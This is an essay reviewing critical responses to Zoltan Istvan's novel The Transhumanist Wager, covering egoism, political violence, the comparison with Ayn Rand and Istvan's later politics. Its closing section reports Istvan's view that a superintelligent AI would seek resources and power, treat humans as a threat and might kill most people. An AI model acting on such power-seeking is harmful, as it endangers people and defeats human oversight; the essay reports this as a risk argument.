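On 20 October 2013, the London Futurists held an online discussion between Istvan and three reviewers of his novel: Giulio Prisco, Chris Armstrong and Rick Searle. One advertised question was which parts of the book's future are attractive and which are "abhorrent". Most of the transhumanists who reviewed the novel want people to live much longer, but they disagree about whether that aim justifies egoism and force.

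Armstrong calls The Transhumanist Wager his new favourite novel. Prisco, who describes himself as a radical transhumanist, loves and hates it. He found it a page-turner and admires the questions it raises, but he regards Jethro as a fundamentalist, just like his enemy, Reverend Belinas. Prisco thinks most evils come from people being certain they have all the answers and wanting to crush anyone who disagrees.

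### Whether the novel defeats its own purpose

The most hostile review came from Searle, who is not the philosopher John Searle discussed earlier. He wrote about the novel in two blog posts, Utopia or Dystopia's *Stalinism as Transhumanism* and the earlier "Betting Against The Transhumanist Wager". The earlier post judges the book by Jethro's own First Law, which tells transhumanists to safeguard their existence above all else. Searle's argument runs roughly as follows:

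1. Research into longer life needs money, political support and public goodwill.
2. The novel insults or threatens nearly every human community.
3. People who take it as a guide to transhumanism will turn against the movement.
4. The research will then slow down, and people who hoped to benefit from it will die sooner.

Under the First Law, then, Istvan should not have published the book. Searle considers this loss of support a much bigger danger to transhumanists than attacks by religious terrorists.

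Searle expects the worst damage outside the West. In the novel, Jethro's forces destroy the Kaaba in Mecca, the Wailing Wall in Jerusalem and the Great Mosque of Djenné in Mali. Searle imagines someone in Saudi Arabia who owns a few transhumanist books. After Istvan's novel, that person might burn them to protect their family, and perhaps their science books too.

David Wood, who chaired the London discussion, shares some of these worries. In his post on dw2, he lists four possible objections to the wager and to any similarly single-minded pursuit of personal transcendence:

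1. People who chase "greatness" may lose the goodness they already have and end up worse off.
2. They also have obligations to their families, loved ones and communities.
3. If they are too strident, they may antagonise people who could have been allies.
4. They may be wrong about what science and technology can achieve.

Wood says that Jethro confronts all four objections in the story. Zoe, for instance, understands Jethro's logic but finds his methods unrealistic. Wood read the book with "a growing mix of horror and, yes, admiration", and came away wanting to work with other people instead of alienating them. He calls this his own transhumanist wager, a bet that cooperation will achieve Istvan's goal sooner.

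Searle predicts a backlash but gives no evidence that one has begun. The novel may also have won people over. Istvan told Prisco that he wanted to persuade young readers to choose careers in science over business, law or advertising. Armstrong has no doubt that the book will inspire many new transhumanists. Neither side offers figures, so it is hard to say whether the novel has helped or hurt research.

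Searle's argument shows at most that preaching Jethro's philosophy is unwise. Someone could believe all of TEF and keep quiet about it. If being open about it would lose them support, the First Law would even require them to praise altruism in public. The wager itself is less vulnerable to this objection, because a person can give money to a laboratory without threatening anyone.

### Treating people as means

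Searle objects on moral grounds that Jethro values people only for their usefulness. On Utopia or Dystopia, he quotes a passage in which Jethro looks people in the eye and often fails "to recognize anything of utility". The novel also contains a "Humanicide Formula", under which anyone who ultimately hampers transhuman progress should be eliminated. Searle can't tell whether Jethro wrote it or his enemies invented it as propaganda, but he thinks it fits TEF either way.

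Searle blames a narrow idea of technology. He says Istvan judges people as if they were mobile phones, to be thrown away when they no longer meet the standard. Searle would also count law, religion and the Golden Rule as technologies, since people use them to guide how they live together. Someone who wants to improve human life would then have a reason to improve these as well as the human body.

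Gennady Stolyarov is more sympathetic to egoism. In his review for IEET, he endorses the novelist Ayn Rand's view that people should sacrifice neither themselves to others nor others to themselves. But Jethro admits under interrogation by Belinas that he would kill his wife "a thousand times over" to reach his goals. Stolyarov thinks Jethro should have answered that nobody ever needs to make such a sacrifice to advance their own life.

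That answer is too easy. If Jethro and another patient both needed the last dose of a drug, Stolyarov's principle would forbid Jethro from killing the other patient to get it, even though he could die without it. A person who follows the First Law can't accept that limit, so Stolyarov has to reject the First Law itself, not just Jethro's answer to Belinas.

Benedikter and colleagues ask how a majority of people could become omnipotent without coming into conflict. At most one person can have power over everyone else. Jethro wants a "universal dictatorship", though he would settle for "a draw". If ten equally strong omnipotenders fought until only one was left, each would have a 10 per cent chance of surviving, so the First Law would favour a truce that offered better odds.

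But the Second Law requires each of them to gain power as quickly as possible. Anyone who pulled ahead would threaten the others, who would then have a reason to attack while they still could. A government strong enough to enforce the truce could solve the problem, but an omnipotender would want to control it, and Jethro ends up ruling the world himself.

Benedikter and colleagues also complain that Istvan never explains what he means by "reasonable". The word matters because he presents the wager as the choice of a reasoning person. If being reasonable means choosing effective ways to reach one's goals, then a mother who gives up her own treatment to pay for her child's may be reasonable. If it means putting one's own survival first, she is unreasonable by definition, and Istvan has assumed the egoism he needs to defend.

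They suggest dropping the word "Egocentric" and keeping a "Teleological Functionalism" that aims to improve as many lives as possible. Altruists also have reason to want longer lives and better minds, since both would help them care for others. It is less clear what would remain of Jethro's philosophy, because all three of his laws assume that the transhumanist's own survival comes first.

### Whether Jethro's enemies excuse him

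Armstrong defends Jethro by pointing out that governments in the novel have already declared war on transhumanists, though he has misgivings about some of Jethro's actions. He reads the novel as a warning about what could happen if people who fear change use force to stop it.

Armstrong also suspects that readers dislike Jethro's words more than his deeds, and that they would object much less if Jethro did the same things without making speeches about them. That may be true of some readers, but Stolyarov and Prisco both object to what Jethro does.

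Stolyarov supported Jethro's actions for most of the book, because the other side had started the violence. He changed his mind when Transhumania went on the offensive. According to his IEET review, Transhumania had the technology to eliminate only those who had attacked it or planned the attacks. It could then have left everyone else unable to destroy it but free to decide for themselves about longer life.

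He proposes a different ending, in which citizens of the old nations come to see that their leaders' war on science is wasteful and destructive, and replace them with politicians who would rather trade with Transhumania than fight it. Some of these politicians are attracted by the technology, and others are being practical. The rest of the world then accepts life extension gradually and without conquest.

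This ending is a problem for Armstrong's defence. Persecution can justify fighting back, but self-defence does not justify destroying the Vatican if Transhumania could have made itself safe without doing so. Jethro's side warned people to leave, but Prisco notes that hundreds of believers were still praying in St Peter's Square when the missile struck. Prisco finds it even harder to accept that Jethro would commit genocide if he thought it necessary.

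Still, Prisco takes the need for self-defence seriously. He contrasts Jethro with Preston Langmore, a gentle transhumanist leader who would be content if his grandchildren became immortal. Langmore cannot protect his colleagues from murder, so Jethro takes over. Prisco thinks a real movement under attack would probably produce someone like Jethro, though he clearly hopes this never happens.

Armstrong has also offered a different reading, in which Jethro thinks he has already partly left his human origins behind. In this reading, he behaves like a highly evolved machine intelligence and follows the morality he expects such a machine to adopt. The novel gives this some support. Jethro tells the world to imitate "a goal-driven computer", and an essay in the story recommends the "cold clarity" of a superintelligent machine. This helps to explain why he is so ruthless, but it doesn't excuse him,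 because a machine can pursue a bad goal as efficiently as a good one.

In *Stalinism as Transhumanism*, Searle argues that violence can protect people who already belong together but cannot create a new society. Stalin tried to speed up history by force, and his collectivisation of farming alone killed at least 5 million people. Searle directs most of this argument at the writer Steve Fuller, but sees the same faith in violence in Istvan's novel.

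He adds that even the usual excuse for Stalin would not apply. The Soviet Union was copying an industrial revolution that had already happened elsewhere, and powerful classes stood in its way. No country today has a finished transhuman technology for others to copy, and opinions about such technology do not divide neatly by class or religion. Searle doubts that Fuller's ideas would lead to widespread violence. He is more worried that they would attract "sadists and kooks", whose random attacks would turn the public against transhumanism.

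### The comparison with Ayn Rand

Reviewers often compare the novel with *Atlas Shrugged* (1957) by Ayn Rand, a Russian-American writer who championed capitalism. Rand called her philosophy Objectivism. She held that reality doesn't depend on what anyone believes, that people can understand it through reason, and that they should rationally pursue their own goals. In *Atlas Shrugged*, the inventor John Galt persuades the most talented people to go on strike and move to a hidden valley, and the economy collapses without them.

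Istvan has encouraged the comparison with Rand. In *Ayn Rand and the Posthuman*, the literary scholar Ben Murnane (2018) cites a message that Istvan posted for Rand's fans on Goodreads. Istvan told them that his novel applies many of her ideas, but that some of them will soon be obsolete because many people will no longer be human in 30 to 50 years.

Murnane finds Rand's influence even in the opening lines. Rand's earlier novel *The Fountainhead* begins "Howard Roark laughed", and Istvan's begins "Jethro Knights growled". Both men are alone with nature, but Roark, an architect, sees granite and trees he can build with, while Jethro sees a wave that is about to kill him. Rand's hero wants to be happy within a normal lifespan, whereas Istvan's thinks anyone who loves life will want to keep it forever.

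For Rand, the most basic choice is whether to live. Murnane suggests that Istvan adds another, whether to live forever, and explains that Istvan sees transhumanism as a logical extension of Rand's individualism. But a person can choose life and pursue their own happiness without wanting to live forever. Rand's philosophy may make the wager more appealing, but it doesn't supply the reason the wager lacks for putting survival before every other goal.

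The comparison also fails on the use of force. Rand thought it wrong to start using force against others. Benedikter and colleagues claim that she nevertheless excuses extreme violence, including murder, in *Atlas Shrugged*. Murnane, more carefully, writes that one of Rand's heroes kills a guard who will not stand aside during a rescue, and feels no remorse, but that Galt's revolution is a strike, not a coup.

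The world's navies attack first, but Jethro uses the war to conquer the planet. Some of his policies would have pleased Rand, such as low taxes and an end to public pensions and welfare. Others are hard to reconcile with individual liberty. The state decides who may have children, and ignorance is a crime punishable by fines and hard labour. Jethro rules for 17 years before he allows elections. Murnane calls the result "libertarian totalitarianism".

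Rand's ideas therefore help explain Jethro's egoism and dislike of welfare, but not his dictatorship. Murnane looks to Friedrich Nietzsche, the nineteenth-century philosopher who wrote about a "will to power", to explain the dictatorship. Jethro calls his own version a "will to evolution" and believes everyone is born to conquer others.

### Whether freedom from government would speed up research

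Inventors in Galt's valley and Transhumania make rapid technical progress once they escape taxes and regulation. Murnane doubts that innovation works like this, citing the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that governments in the most successful economies often lead innovation. Computers, the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology all began with public funding, when private investors saw little use for them. Transhumanists who want longer lives may therefore need the governments that Jethro abolishes.

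Searle thinks Istvan also undervalues public health. He writes on Utopia or Dystopia that fairly ordinary public health measures were responsible for most of the near doubling of human lifespans. Good schools, nutrition and loving homes have likewise done more for intelligence than any brain technology so far. If societies neglected these things to pursue immortality, average lifespans could fall just as scientists were learning to slow ageing.

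He believes impatience leads transhumanists to this mistake. Those who hope to become immortal in their own lifetimes may panic as the years pass without a breakthrough, and Jethro is cruel because he thinks he will die unless he overturns the world. Searle expects medicine to keep people healthy into their eighties long before anyone knows whether immortality is possible. Many religious people would support that goal too, so it could attract much wider political backing.

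This is a strong argument about what a society should fund, but it has less force against an egoist. A healthy, wealthy 50-year-old already has clean water and vaccines, so better public health may add little to their life. A cure for ageing could add centuries, even if it is much less likely. The egoist does need other people's children to grow up healthy and well educated, because some of them will do the research, but that is a reason to invest in future scientists, not in everyone who is ill.

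### Istvan's later politics

Istvan promoted the Three Laws under his own name, but he distanced himself from Jethro when he ran for president. Benedikter and colleagues cite a January 2015 interview with Wood in which Istvan rejected TEF and Jethro's methods as a basis for his campaign. He wanted transhumanists to compete civilly with governments and religious opponents and to win people over through publicity.

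Istvan's policies also differed from Jethro's. Jethro abolishes welfare, while Istvan called for free education at every level and argued that a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) would become unavoidable if machines took most jobs. He also wanted programmes to give all children access to better health technology, whatever their parents could afford.

Istvan could have supported a basic income without giving up egoism. He argued that without some redistribution there would be revolutions, and that rich people would rather part with some money than become "despised rulers" in a ruined society. Jethro could accept that argument, because a revolution might kill him. Another of Istvan's columns from 2015 is harder to reconcile with TEF, because in it he says that he aims "to do the most good for the greatest amount of people".

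Benedikter and colleagues find Istvan's position inconsistent because he seems to decide case by case whether one of his ideas is serious politics or just fiction. He has also changed parties. After running for president for the Transhumanist Party, he announced a campaign for governor of California as a Libertarian in 2017, and he ran for the same office as a Democrat in 2026.

In Merion West in 2024, Istvan stayed closer to the novel when he linked morality to how much time people have left. This is plausible as a description of behaviour, because someone who expects to live for centuries has more reason to care about their reputation and the state of the planet than someone with a week to live.

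But it doesn't follow that people with little time left may treat others worse. If it did, a dying man would be allowed to steal medicine from a healthy child. A lack of time wouldn't excuse Jethro's worst acts anyway, because by the time he attacks the world's monuments, his scientists have already put indefinite lifespans within reach.

### Istvan's doubts about superintelligent AI

Istvan was once optimistic about artificial intelligence. In a January 2015 column, he asked whether an AI smarter than people should become president, since it would be free of lobbyists and selfishness. By early 2026 he was much more pessimistic. In *The Only Politician Thinking Clearly About Superintelligence*, an interview with Shapira for the online show Doom Debates, he put the chance that AI will kill most people at 50 per cent or more and thought it could happen within ten years.

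He says his studies at Oxford changed his mind. He now expects a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to seek resources and power and to see humans as a threat. He compares building one to inviting more powerful aliens to Earth. He still supports other kinds of AI and hopes people will one day merge with AI, but he would try to prevent superintelligence at least until people can merge with or control it.

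Istvan told Shapira that he supports an international agreement with some way to pause AI development. He thinks this will probably require a world government, which he would prefer to create through treaties, though he doubts it would happen peacefully. He rarely raises the subject with voters because he believes it loses him votes.

He says he opposes superintelligence because he wants himself, his family and his society to "live indefinitely", and he considers a 50 per cent risk too high. He does not mention the Transhumanist Wager in this explanation.
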